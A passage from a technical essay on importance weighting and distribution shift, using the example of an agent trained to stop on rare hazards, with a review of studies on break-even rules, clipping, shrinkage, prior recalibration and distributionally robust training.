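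Holstege and colleagues do not ask when weights are better than none, but the answer follows from their two terms. Completing the squares and dropping everything that doesn't depend on p-hat leaves

(a_1 − a_0)² · [(p-hat − p)² + eta_n · (p-hat − q)²].

Call p − q the true shift and p-hat − q the estimated shift. Without weights the estimated shift is zero, and the bracket reduces to the square of the true shift. Weighted training has the lower error if

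(estimated − true)² + eta_n · estimated² < true².

Expanding the first square and cancelling gives (1 + eta_n) · estimated² < 2 · estimated · true. The left side is positive, so both shifts must have the same sign, and division gives the rule

0 < estimated shift / true shift < 2 / (1 + eta_n).

With unlimited data, eta_n is zero, and the weights do harm only if they make more than twice the true shift. When eta_n is 1, exact weights are no better than none, and above 1 they are worse. A weaker correction can still help at these higher values. Weights that make only half the true shift, for example, help until eta_n reaches 3.

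Holstege and colleagues check their formulas by simulation with a training share of 0.9, a true share of 0.5, a noise variance of 1, and an intercept difference of 1. With these settings, 1,000 examples and 50 features would give an eta_n of 0.57. The best weights are then based on a share of 0.64 instead of 0.5, and weighting helps for any estimate of the true share between 0.39 and 0.9. With 100 features, eta_n is 1.12, and weights based on the true share do slightly worse than no weights.

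Under this rule, with 100 features and the same noise and intercept difference, exact weights begin to outperform unweighted training at about 630 examples if hazards make up 20% of the mix, 10,200 if they make up 1%, and 50,600 if they make up 0.2%. So oversampling hazards makes the correction more reliable as well as more necessary.

If the two groups have the same intercept, weighted training does not outperform unweighted training however much data there is, because the weights have no bias to remove and only add noise.

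An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for any particular log. Averaged over these errors, weighted training does better than unweighted training if the squared ratio of the estimate's standard error to the true shift is below (1 − eta_n) / (1 + eta_n). Suppose hazards make up 0.2% of the mix but their true frequency is 0.1%. The shift is 0.001, which is also the standard error from a log of 1,000 tasks, so weights from that log are on average no better than no weights, even with unlimited training data. A log of 10,000 tasks lowers the squared ratio to 0.1, and weighted training then does better as long as eta_n is below about 0.82.

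### The rule and the running example

In the running example, the true shift on the 20% mix is from 0.2 to 0.001. The tenfold overestimate makes 95% of this shift and the tenfold underestimate makes 100.5% of it. By the standards of the regression model, both are nearly perfect. The costs of the threshold agent, which assume unlimited data, agree that either is much better than no weights on this mix:

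| Training | Cost per 1,000 situations |
|---|---|
| Correct weights | 217 |
| Unweighted, 0.2% hazards in the mix | 238 |
| Weights from the tenfold underestimate | 352 |
| Weights from the tenfold overestimate | 442 |
| Unweighted, 20% hazards in the mix | 921 |

Weighting with any estimate below 20% does better than unweighted training on the 20% mix. Even an estimate of zero does better, because an agent that never stops loses 500 per 1,000 situations, while the unweighted agent stops in 92% of ordinary situations.

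The order changes if the developers oversample hazards only slightly. An agent trained without weights on a mix with 0.2% hazards learns to expect hazards twice as often as they really occur, but it costs only 21 more than the optimum. Agents trained with weights based on a hazard rate ten times too high or too low do worse. Weighted training beats this unweighted agent only if the estimated hazard rate is between about 0.047% and 0.2%, which is within roughly a factor of two of the true rate.

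The regression rule gets one of these cases wrong. The true shift is from 0.002 to 0.001, and an estimate of 0.0001 produces a shift 1.9 times as large, so with plenty of data the rule would narrowly favour the weights. This is because squared error depends on the difference between two frequencies, and 0.0001 is 0.0009 away from 0.001, while 0.002 is 0.001 away. But the agent's threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, so an error by a factor of ten is much bigger than an error by a factor of two. For rare hazards, developers should therefore compare ratios. Weights are likely to help if p-hat is wrong by a clearly smaller factor than q is.

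Moderate oversampling still requires an estimate of how often hazards occur, despite the 238. Unweighted training on that mix does well because its hazard frequency happens to be within a factor of two of the true one, and someone who knows the frequency that well could also compute good weights. Unweighted training on a mix with 1% hazards would do worse, at 442, the same as the tenfold overestimate.

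The smaller share also leaves only 20 hazards in 10,000 tasks. If the agent already knew everything about the warning signal except its average in hazards, learning that average from 20 cases would add only about 2 to the cost. The increase would probably be much larger for an agent that had to learn what a hazard looks like from those 20 cases.

### When exact weights are not the best weights

Holstege and colleagues tested their theory on networks by searching for better importance weights than the standard ones. Their procedure fits the model with the current weights, measures its loss on held-out data, adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and repeats. To limit computation, they first trained each network normally and then applied the weights only when retraining its last layer.

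The experiments used three data sets in which one group is very small. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the rare group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell how two sentences relate, and the rare group is pairs where a word such as "never" suggests the wrong answer. Every group counted equally in the test. The table shows accuracy for ordinary loss weighting, averaged over five runs, with the standard weights before the slash and the optimised weights after it.

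| Data set | Training examples | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 90.9% / 92.0% | 82.6% / 85.4% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 90.5% / 90.7% | 85.7% / 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 50,000 | 84.0% / 84.3% | 72.1% / 76.1% |

The average improved most on the smallest data set, as the theory predicts. When the researchers trained on fractions of CelebA, the benefit peaked at around 10% of the data and was smaller at 5%, probably because the held-out set was too small to guide the search.

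Holstege and colleagues also tried four other weighting methods on each data set. In 12 of the 15 combinations, optimised weights improved the target measure by a margin significant at the 10% level. The largest gain was 5.6 percentage points. But on CelebA, one method's worst-group accuracy fell by 3.7 points, even though the weights were optimised to raise it.

These experiments support the claim that exact weights are often too extreme, but they don't show that such weights are worse than none, because the published comparisons include no unweighted model. The shift they correct is also in the opposite direction from the one in the running example. Giving the 56 waterbirds on land a quarter of the total influence requires a weight of about 21 for each, so the model depends heavily on those few pictures. Correcting for oversampled hazards mostly means ignoring examples, which adds much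 less noise. With the correct weights on the 20% mix, the variance in the regression model rises by only 25%, the same increase as from discarding a fifth of the data.

The search is no help against a wrong frequency estimate, because it judges each candidate by its loss on held-out data, weighted by p/q.

### Evidence from other models

Weights can correct for a shift only if the shift changes which model is best. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, base a test for covariate shift on this. They compare the unweighted model with one trained to minimize its worst-case loss, which is its loss under whichever reweighting in a set of plausible shifts hurts it most. They prove that if a single model is best under every plausible shift, and the training distribution lies well inside the set, then the unweighted model is as good as any. A clear gap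 between the two models' worst-case losses therefore means that no single model is best under every plausible shift and that weights could help.

They applied the test to linear models on eight small classification data sets (208 to 1,000 examples each), the fuel consumption of 392 cars from three cities, and the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. They found a significant gap only for the cars and for a data set on liver disorders. They found none when they used a flexible model instead of a linear one.

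Next, the researchers created actual shifts and tried four weighting methods, including a clustering method that Cortes and colleagues published in 2008. Weighting reduced the loss on the liver and car data. On the other datasets it did not significantly reduce the loss, and in some cases the loss rose. This is quite strong evidence against routine weighting, because the researchers had built the shifts in the classification data to include cases that even the robust model handled badly.

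Whether a data set appears to need correction still depends on the range of shifts one considers plausible. Wen and colleagues report that no data set would have appeared to need correction under a weaker adversary, and all of them would have under a stronger one.

Weighting can improve one model and harm another trained on the same data. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. They trained on 90,000 people and tested on 9,000 whose ages followed a different distribution. Weighting by age improved a linear model but made gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, less accurate. Gradient boosting already fitted both young and old participants, so there was no misfit for the weights to correct, and it outperformed the linear model with or without the shift in ages.

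In *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014) found that weighting did not significantly improve a tagger on any of five new domains. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They trained theirs on the Wall Street Journal and tested it on web answers, reviews, emails, weblogs and newsgroups. To get the weights, they trained a classifier to tell newspaper sentences from sentences in the new domain, and gave more weight to newspaper sentences that resembled the new domain. They tried three kinds of features for this classifier, with the same result.

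The classifier might have been at fault, so they also drew weights at random, 500 times from each of three distributions. None of the random weightings produced a significant gain, and most left accuracy about the same or slightly lower. With so many sentences to weight, random draws could easily miss a good set of weights, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The study's explanation is more convincing. Between 22% and 30% of the words in the new domains did not occur in the training text, compared with 11.5% in newspaper test data, and weighting newspaper sentences cannot teach a tagger words that they do not contain. When Plank and colleagues used an online dictionary to restrict the possible tags of unseen words, accuracy rose significantly in all five domains, including from 94.6% to 96.0% on newsgroups. Similarly, developers whose agent fails on a kind of hazard missing from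 the mix should collect examples of it before they refine the weights.

Both 2014 studies used models far simpler than current agents, but Vo and Truong got similar results in 2025 with image networks, where weights failed to correct for a scarce class. Developers can also change the mix of training data, as Zbib and colleagues did with refusals, but they still have to choose a target balance.

### The case for weighting

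Vogel and colleagues defend weights with an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. They grouped the classes into 33 strata, such as birds and vehicles, then removed pictures so that some strata were much scarcer in training than in the test. A linear model on top of a trained network left the right class out of its five best guesses for 13.0% of pictures. Weighting by stratum lowered this error to 12.0%. Without the artificial shift, the error was 10.2%, so weighting closed about a third of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the smaller training set, since creating the shift meant discarding pictures. Weighting helped a small neural network less, lowering its error from 14.3% to 13.8%.

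Vogel and colleagues also use simple distributions to show when weights matter with unlimited data. In one example, positive cases become steadily more common along a line and negative cases steadily rarer, so the two overlap everywhere. The best cut-off depends on the share of positives in use, p. A classifier trained for a share q has an error rate (q − p)² higher than the best one. If half the training cases are positive but only 10% are in use, the excess is 16 percentage points. Weights based on an estimate of p, p-hat, change the excess to (p-hat − p)², which is the break-even rule with eta_n equal to zero. Vogel and colleagues find that weights make little difference where positive and negative cases hardly overlap.

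This reconciles most of the findings. The negative results come largely from problems where one model fits the whole range of inputs, or where the training data lacks what the model needs. By contrast, when an agent's warning signals are ambiguous and its training heavily oversamples a hazard, there is a large bias that weights can remove.

Vogel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for rough estimates. If p-hat is within ζ of the true frequency, replacing the true frequency with p-hat changes a classifier's error rate by at most 2ζ, so the classifier with the lowest estimated error is at most 4ζ worse than the best one. An estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.001 could then lower accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. The bound is reassuring only if all mistakes are equally bad. When a missed hazard counts 500 times as much as a needless stop, the bound becomes 500 times larger, which is far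 more than the loss from stopping every time.

### A sensitivity analysis

General results can't tell developers whether the weights help their own agent. They can find out with some held-out tasks and two extra training runs:

1. Run the weighted and the unweighted agent on the held-out tasks and record the average loss in each stratum separately, L_h for hazards and L_o for ordinary situations.
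2. Compute the expected cost, p · L_h + (1 − p) · L_o, for every p in the plausible frequency set. This requires no further training.
3. Retrain with weights for the lowest and the highest plausible frequency, and add both agents to the comparison.
4. Find the frequency at which the chosen agent stops being better than the unweighted one, and report it as a multiple of the estimate.

A single weighted score can't replace the first step, because it would hide an error in p-hat and can mislead when the sample is small. In *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, Kouw and Loog (2018) drew 10,000 tiny validation sets for a simple classifier and used the weighted loss on each to choose a regularisation setting. The weighted loss was correct on average, but its distribution was skewed. With two examples per set, about two thirds of the sets led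 to a setting that was too high, and the rest led to one that was too low by about twice as much. This imbalance had nearly disappeared at 32 examples, although Kouw and Loog expect problems with more inputs to need more examples.

In the running example, a natural sample of 1,000 tasks also gives a skewed estimate of the agent's cost. For the correctly weighted agent, there is a 77% chance that the sample contains no missed hazard, and the estimate is then about 89 instead of the true 217. In the other 23% of samples, the estimate is almost 600 or more. If the developers instead set aside 2,000 tasks from the oversampled mix, they have about 400 hazards for measuring L_h.

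Suppose they estimate the frequency at 0.001 but can't rule out any value between 0.0001 and 0.01. The last three columns of the table show the cost per 1,000 situations for three possible true frequencies.

| Agent | L_h | L_o | True p = 0.0001 | True p = 0.001 | True p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for 0.0001 | 345 | 0.006 | 41 | 352 | 3,460 |
| Weights for 0.001 | 128 | 0.089 | 102 | 217 | 1,371 |
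| Weights for 0.01 | 18 | 0.425 | 426 | 442 | 596 |
| Unweighted, 20% mix | 0.2 | 0.921 | 921 | 921 | 914 |

The agent with weights for 0.001 is far better than the unweighted one if the estimate is right, but worse if hazards are ten times as common. The two cost the same where the odds of a hazard equal the difference in L_o divided by the difference in L_h:

p / (1 − p) = (0.921 − 0.089) / (128.3 − 0.2) ≈ 0.0065.

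The developers would report that the weights stop helping if hazards are more than about 6.5 times as common as estimated. That is within the plausible range, so they can't claim that weighting is safe. The figure is uncertain because L_h comes from only 400 hazards. Allowing two standard errors either way gives a break-even frequency between 0.55% and 0.78%.

The result depends on which unweighted agent is used for comparison. Compared with an agent trained on a mix with 0.2% hazards, weights that assume a hazard frequency of 0.1% stop helping once the true frequency reaches 0.14%. A developer who reports only the comparison with the agent trained on 20% hazards makes the weights look more robust than they are.

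The agent with weights for 0.01 does better than the unweighted one on the 20% mix until hazards reach 2.8% of situations, and its cost never exceeds 596 within the plausible range. But if the original estimate was right, its cost is 442 instead of 217. A developer training for the worst case would accept that increase, but one who trusts the estimate might not.

Retraining at the two ends of the range also shows whether the estimate matters. Plotted against frequency, a fixed agent's cost is a straight line, and the lowest achievable cost never falls below the straight line between two of its points. An agent that is best at both ends is therefore best at every frequency in between. Unlike the theorem of Wen and colleagues, this argument doesn't require the training mix to lie inside the range, and an oversampled mix often lies outside it. In the marked-folders case, with enough training,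 both retrained agents would have the same losses, so the developers could stop worrying about p.

Real training runs vary by chance, so the developers should repeat each one with a few random seeds before drawing conclusions from a small difference. They should also check that the agents meet hazards equally often. Otherwise each agent has its own p, and comparing them at a shared frequency would be wrong.

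## Clipping, flattening and shrinking the weights

Large weights make training noisy because a few examples then determine much of what the agent learns. Statisticians have developed several ways to moderate them, but these methods mostly don't protect against wrong weights caused by a poor estimate of p. They change a weight according to its size, which doesn't indicate whether the weight is correct.

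### Caps and floors

The simplest method is clipping. A cap c replaces each weight w with min(w, c), and a floor raises any weight below it.

In the running example, hazards make up 20% of the mix and their correct weight is 0.005. The tenfold errors change that weight to 0.05 or 0.0005. All three weights are far below any cap a developer would choose, so a cap of 5 leaves the regrets at 224 and 134 per 1,000 situations.

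A floor does affect these hazards. Developers might add one to keep 2,000 carefully staged cases from having almost no effect on the loss. But a floor of 0.05 gives the hazard ten times its correct weight, even if the estimate of p is perfect. The cost rises from 217 to 440, about the same as with the tenfold overestimate.

The cap matters when hazards are scarce in the training data. If they make up 0.0001 of the mix while p is still 0.001, the correct weight is 10, and a cap of 5 halves it. With unlimited data, this raises the cost from 217 to 235.

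In return, the cap makes the estimated loss less noisy. A training set of 10,000 such tasks contains one hazard on average. For an agent that never stops, the true loss from hazards is 0.5 per situation. With the correct weight, the estimated loss is 0.5 times the number of hazards in the set, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and its mean squared error is 0.25. With the cap, the estimate is too low by 0.25 on average, but its standard deviation falls to 0.25 and its mean squared error to 0.125.

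More generally, if the set contains m hazards on average and we multiply their correct weight by s, the squared error is proportional to

(1 − s)² + s²/m,

which is smallest at s = m/(m + 1). One expected hazard justifies half the correct weight, and ten justify 91% of it. The best cap therefore rises with the amount of data.

*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) recommends, as a general rule, a cap of √n for weights that average 1, where n is the number of samples. The bias comes only from samples whose weight exceeds the cap, so it approaches zero as the cap rises. The variance is at most proportional to c/n, where c is the cap, so it approaches zero if the cap rises more slowly than n. A cap of √n meets both conditions, even when the unclipped estimate has infinite variance.

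Ionides also finds that for heavy-tailed weights, whose density falls as w to the power −(a + 2), the best cap grows as n to the power 1/(1 + a) if a is below 1. A heavier tail calls for a higher cap because clipping then removes more of the quantity being estimated. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) derives a cap that grows as a power of n/ln(2/δ). A smaller δ makes the error bound more likely to hold but lowers the cap.

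With only two strata, the growing cap soon has no effect. A weight of 10 exceeds √n only with fewer than 100 tasks. If the estimate were 0.01, the hazard's weight would be 100, and the cap would stop limiting it at 10,000 tasks. From then on, the agent would train with the full tenfold error. Ionides's guarantee assumes the unclipped weights are correct.

A fixed cap of 5 would limit the harm from this overestimate, reducing the cost from 442 to 234. But it gives the hazard a weight of 5 for every estimate above about 0.0005, so in that range the weight depends on the developers' choice of cap and not on their evidence about p. If the hazard's frequency were 0.01, the weight would be a twentieth of the correct one. The cap also doesn't help with an underestimate. An estimate of 0.0001 gives a weight of 1, which is already below the cap, so the cost stays at 352.

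*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest weights and uses the fit to stabilise them, which is gentler than a hard cap. The paper reports that this works better in practice than earlier methods. The method needs many different weights, but two strata provide only two distinct weights.

Clipping also changes the average weight. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, require estimated weights to average 1 over the training data, because the weights times the training density should form a probability distribution. With the floor of 0.05, the average in the running example is 1.009. That is harmless for a single decision, but in the Q-learning algorithm that multiplies only its target by the weight, it would raise a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.9989, and the agent would look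 about 900 steps ahead instead of 100. Dividing the clipped weights by their average prevents this, but the hazard still has ten times too much weight relative to the rest.

### Moving every weight towards 1

Developers can move all the weights part of the way towards 1, the value in unweighted training, instead of changing only the extreme ones. Three methods do this with different formulas.

Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, raises each weight to a power τ between 0 and 1. Setting τ = 0 removes the weighting, and setting τ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged.

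Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, replace p/q with the relative density ratio,

p / (α · p + (1 − α) · q).

This weight can never exceed 1/α, because its denominator is always at least α · p. With α = 0.5, for example, no weight can exceed 2, however rare the stratum is in the training data.

*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli et al., 2019) shrinks each weight w toward 1 by replacing it with 1 + λ · (w − 1). At λ = 0.5, a weight of 10 becomes 5.5.

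When each parameter is 0.5, the relative ratio is the harmonic mean of w and 1, the flattened weight is their geometric mean and the shrunken weight is their arithmetic mean. The table shows how each one changes the hazard's weight and the cost per 1,000 situations. It assumes a perfect estimate of p and unlimited data, so it includes the bias but not the benefit of less noise.

| Method | Hazard weight, 20% of mix | Cost | Hazard weight, 0.01% of mix | Cost |
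|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0.005 | 217 | 10 | 217 |
| Cap of 5 | 0.005 | 217 | 5 | 235 |
| Relative ratio | 0.010 | 245 | 1.8 | 303 |
| Flattening | 0.071 | 524 | 3.2 | 262 |
| Shrinkage towards 1 | 0.50 | 844 | 5.5 | 231 |
| No weights | 1 | 921 | 1 | 352 |

Relative ratios train the agent on a harmonic mean of a hazard's true frequency and its frequency in the training data. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so relative ratios do little harm when the hazard is oversampled but remove most of the correction when it is scarce in the data. Shrinkage does the opposite because it uses an arithmetic mean, which stays close to the larger number. On the 20% mix, half-strength shrinkage trains the agent as if 10% of situations were hazards, about a hundred times the true rate of 0.1%. Flattening at the same strength averages the odds geometrically, so the agent trains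 for a hazard frequency of about 1.6%.

An error in the estimate comes on top of this. With flattening, the relative weight error is

250^(1 − τ) · kappa^τ,

where 250 is the relative weight error of unweighted training on this mix and kappa is the error in the unflattened weights. At τ = 0.5, the tenfold overestimate gives an error of about 50, and the cost rises from 442 to 731. The tenfold underestimate gives an error of about 5, and the cost falls slightly, from 352 to 330. This small improvement is luck, because the flattening happens to push in the opposite direction to the mistake.

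Kimura and Hino note that plain weights are unbiased but unstable, while flattened and relative weights are more robust but somewhat biased. They also describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which could be used to choose τ or α but, like any weighted score, would inherit the error in p-hat.

In 2011, Yamada and colleagues compared the methods on a real task, predicting what a new user was doing from the motion sensor of an iPod touch. The training data were 500 labelled samples from 20 other people. The table shows average accuracy over 100 runs.

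| Task | No weights | Relative, 0.5 | Flattened, 0.5 | Plain weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 80.3% | 88.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Walking or cycling | 88.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |

On the cycling task, plain and flattened importance weights both did worse than no weights. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to unstable estimates of the density ratio. Flattened weights are computed from the estimated ratio, so a bad estimate makes them inaccurate too. Yamada and colleagues instead estimate the relative ratio directly from the data.

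Only weights that depend on a continuous input have that advantage. For strata, the developers know q but have to put p-hat into the formula, so any error in p-hat carries over into the relative ratio. With α = 0.5 on the 20% mix, the tenfold overestimate gives the hazard about 21 times too much relative weight.

### Shrinking according to the evidence

Unlike the other methods, the one from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also estimates the weights and relates the amount of shrinkage to the quality of the estimate. It assumes target shift, which they call label shift.

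The developers estimate the weights using a classifier that may make mistakes. They measure how often it confuses each class with the others on labelled training data. They then run it on unlabelled inputs from deployment, count its predictions for each class, and solve a set of linear equations for the weights that explain the counts. A penalty discourages weights far from 1. *RLSbench* (2023) uses this estimator and recovers each class's deployment frequency by multiplying its weight by its share of the training data.

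For two strata, the unpenalised equations reduce to

p-hat = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate).

The formula corrects the systematic error of a classifier that recognises every hazard but also flags 0.9% of ordinary tasks. This classifier flags 0.9991% of deployment tasks, from which the formula recovers the hazard frequency of 0.001. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it is sensitive to noise. With 10,000 deployment tasks, and 8,000 ordinary training tasks for measuring the false alarm rate, the typical error in p-hat is about 0.0015, which is larger than p itself.

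Shrinkage is supposed to deal with such uncertainty. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the trained classifier is at most

ε_G + (1 − λ) · ‖θ‖ + λ · ε_θ.

Here ε_G is the error from the finite training set, ‖θ‖ is the distance of the true weights from 1, and ε_θ bounds the error in the estimated weights. A small λ leaves much of the shift uncorrected, while a large one adds more of the estimation error.

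The bound is a straight line in λ, so its minimum is always at one end, which means applying the weights in full if the deployment sample is large enough and ignoring them otherwise. But in the 2019 experiments on small images, partial weights beat both full weights and none by at least 10% in accuracy when deployment data was scarce. The bound is evidently too coarse to find the best λ. Holstege and colleagues' formula for the optimal group weight, which adds up squared errors, gives a compromise between full weights and none.

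The rule can also be far too trusting about rare hazards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires a deployment sample of at least

1 / (θ_max² · (σ_min − 1/√n)²),

where θ_max is the largest shift the developers want to allow for, n is the number of labelled training examples, and σ_min measures how well the classifier separates the classes. In the running example, with the classifier above and 10,000 training tasks, this comes to about 26 tasks. A sample of 26 has a 97% chance of containing no hazard at all. The rule accepts it because it measures errors in absolute terms and assumes that no loss exceeds 1. If the hazard's weight is 0 instead of 0.005, that counts as an error of only 0.005, although the agent would then never learn to stop.

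### Truncation in language-model training

Clipping is now common in reinforcement learning for language models, where each weight is the ratio of the probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to the same token. The best direct comparison is in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026).

Truncated and masked importance sampling are two established ways to limit importance weights. Truncated importance sampling replaces the ratio k with min(k, C) for a fixed cap C. Masked importance sampling gives a token zero weight if its ratio is outside an allowed range. The masking method IcePop sets fixed limits on the ratio, while KPop uses a measure of divergence between the two probabilities in the ratio. Developers can also cap or mask the product of the ratios over a whole response.

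Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. Let u be the trainer's probability for a token, and let ε be the difference between the log-odds that the trainer and the sampler give it. Then

k = u + (1 − u) · exp(ε).

Suppose the engines' odds for each token differ by a factor of four. A token with u = 0.1 then has a ratio of 3.7, but one with u = 0.9 has a ratio of only 1.3. A cap of 2 cuts the first ratio almost in half and leaves the second unchanged, although the odds differ by the same factor for both tokens. In the measurements, the size of ε hardly depended on u.

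Their method, calibrated importance sampling, therefore caps exp(ε) at 1 + λ. In terms of the ratio, the weight becomes

min(k, 1 + λ · (1 − u)).

With the default λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for the token with u = 0.1 and 1.23 for the token with u = 0.9.

They also bound the mean squared error of the gradient by the sum of a bias term and a variance term:

b² · (E[(1 − u) · max(exp(ε) − 1 − λ, 0)])² + (b²/n) · E[(u + (1 − u) · min(exp(ε), 1 + λ))²].

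Here b limits the size of each token's gradient and n is the number of tokens, whose contributions the theorem treats as independent. The first term measures how much weight the cap removes. The cap also keeps the expectation in the second term from exceeding (1 + λ)². Without a cap, a few extreme tokens can make that expectation huge. In one trained model, the average of exp(ε) was 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that any finite cap has a similar bound, so the theorem alone doesn't show that their method is better than a fixed cap.

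They tested it on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Small numerical differences can change which parts a token passes through, so the engines' results sometimes differ sharply. They trained all three models on school mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests over three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
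|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap on token ratios | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking with KPop | 33.5% | 36.2% | 69.1% |
| Masking with IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap on the whole response | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The calibrated method had the highest average on every model, but its lead over IcePop was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, about as large as the variation between runs. The evidence that some correction helps is stronger, at least for the smallest model, where every positive λ tested did better than no correction. Setting λ to zero, which cuts every ratio above 1, reduced accuracy to under 9%.

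Truncating the lower side was even more harmful. When Yu and colleagues also raised small ratios to at least (1 + u)/2, average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 34.8% to 6.0%, well below the 28.9% the model had scored before any reinforcement learning. Raising small ratios could barely reduce the variance, because ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of it.

A ratio below 1 means that the sampler produces a token more often than the trainer would, just as a training mix may contain a hazard more often than deployment does. Raising such a ratio is therefore the same operation as setting a minimum weight for an oversampled hazard. The collapse would probably differ in size between the two cases, because the token bias affects every update and the model then generates its own next training data. But both cases suggest leaving small weights unchanged.

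Masking would be even worse for hazard weights. If developers masked all weights outside the range 0.5 to 5, they would remove every hazard from the 20% mix, where the correct weight is 0.005, and every hazard from the scarce mix, where it is 10.

Yu and colleagues compute each ratio from probabilities that the two engines recorded, so apart from rounding they know the correct weight before they clip it. Their experiments therefore don't test whether clipping protects against a wrong estimate of the weight.

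### Changing the frequency after training

If the agent's decision is based on a hazard score, developers can correct a wrong frequency without retraining by dividing the odds of a hazard by kappa, as described for target shift. After unweighted training, kappa is the odds of q divided by the odds of the new frequency. The score has to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 30% of situations scored at 30% are hazards in the mix that training assumed.

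*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) applies this correction to classifiers whose training data has the wrong class frequencies.

In the running example, the developers could train a hazard detector on the 20% mix without weights and move the threshold for stopping instead of converting each score. For a deployment frequency of 0.001, the agent should stop when the unconverted score exceeds 33%. If they later revise the estimate to 0.002, the threshold drops to 20%, and for 0.01 it drops to 4.7%. With unlimited data, the agent would make the same decisions as one trained with weights for the new frequency. The detector also learns from all 2,000 hazards at full weight.

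Saerens and colleagues also estimate the new frequency from unlabelled data, using the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm converts all scores to a provisional frequency, averages them to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. With a signal as weak as the one in the running example, roughly 300,000 unlabelled tasks would be as informative about p as 10,000 correctly labelled tasks.

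The conversion works only if hazards and ordinary situations each look the same as before. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* points out that such methods may fail otherwise, and proposes splitting each class into subclasses and allowing only the subclass frequencies to change. For example, if endangered databases became more common but endangered folders did not, a single new hazard frequency would make the agent too cautious about folders and not cautious enough about databases.

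Poor calibration can also make the converted scores wrong. Suppose an ambiguous situation should score 75% on the 20% mix, which converts to 1.2% at a frequency of 0.001. A network that has memorised its training examples might instead score it 99.9%, which converts to 80%. Developers should check calibration on held-out tasks before converting scores.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually outputs actions, not a probability of danger, so its threshold is part of the policy. In the running example, the agent with weights for 0.01 stops at signals of 0.3, 1.3 and 1.4. After a correction to 0.001, it should carry on at the first two and stop only at 1.4. Its actions alone don't show how close each decision was, so they can't be used to work out which stops to change.

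The agent's probability of stopping can't replace the missing score, because it also depends on the penalty for each mistake, on how much randomness the training encouraged and, in tasks with many steps, on later rewards. Multiplying the odds of stopping by a ratio of frequencies would generally give the wrong policy.

Developers who expect to revise p can train a separate hazard detector and let its converted score decide when the agent must stop. They could also give the agent the assumed frequency as an input and vary it during training, so that they can change it later. Either way, the conversion affects only which situations make the agent cautious. If the agent never learned how to make a backup because hazards had too little weight in training, a better estimate of p won't fix that.

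## Training for the worst case over plausible frequencies

Clipping and shrinking both start from a single estimate of how often the hazard occurs. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a range. The developers specify a plausible frequency set, which contains every deployment frequency that their evidence does not rule out, and look for the policy with the lowest cost at the worst frequency in that set:

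minimise over policies the maximum, over p in the set, of p · L_h + (1 − p) · L_o.

As before, L_h and L_o are the average losses in the two strata. With more than two strata, the expression becomes a sum over all of them, with frequencies that add up to 1.

If the true frequency is in the set, the agent's real cost can't exceed the worst-case cost, apart from sampling noise. But training this way raises the agent's cost at most other frequencies, by an amount that depends on the set and on how the developers define "worst".

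### Finding the policy and the weights together

The worst frequency depends on the policy, so training has to adjust both. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, do this for language models. Without the parts that deal with other kinds of shift, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each stratum and compute the stratum's average loss, L.
2. Multiply the stratum's current frequency by exp(η · L), where η is a step size. Strata with high losses gain the most.
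3. Rescale the frequencies to add up to 1. If they now lie outside the set, replace them with a nearby point inside it (a projection).
4. Take a gradient step on the policy, using the new frequencies to weight the strata.

Suppose the plausible set in the running example runs from 0.01% to 1%, and training starts at 0.1% with η = 0.01. For simplicity, suppose also that the policy adapts fully after each update. At the start, L_h is 128 and L_o is 0.09, so the first update raises the odds of a hazard by a factor of 3.6. Over the first four updates, the assumed frequency rises from 0.1% to 0.36%, 0.58%, 0.79% and 0.99%. The fifth update would take it to 1.17%, but the projection returns it to 1%, where it stays.

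The starting frequency must be above zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. A positive starting frequency avoids one of the failures described earlier, in which a short log contained no hazards and training left them out.

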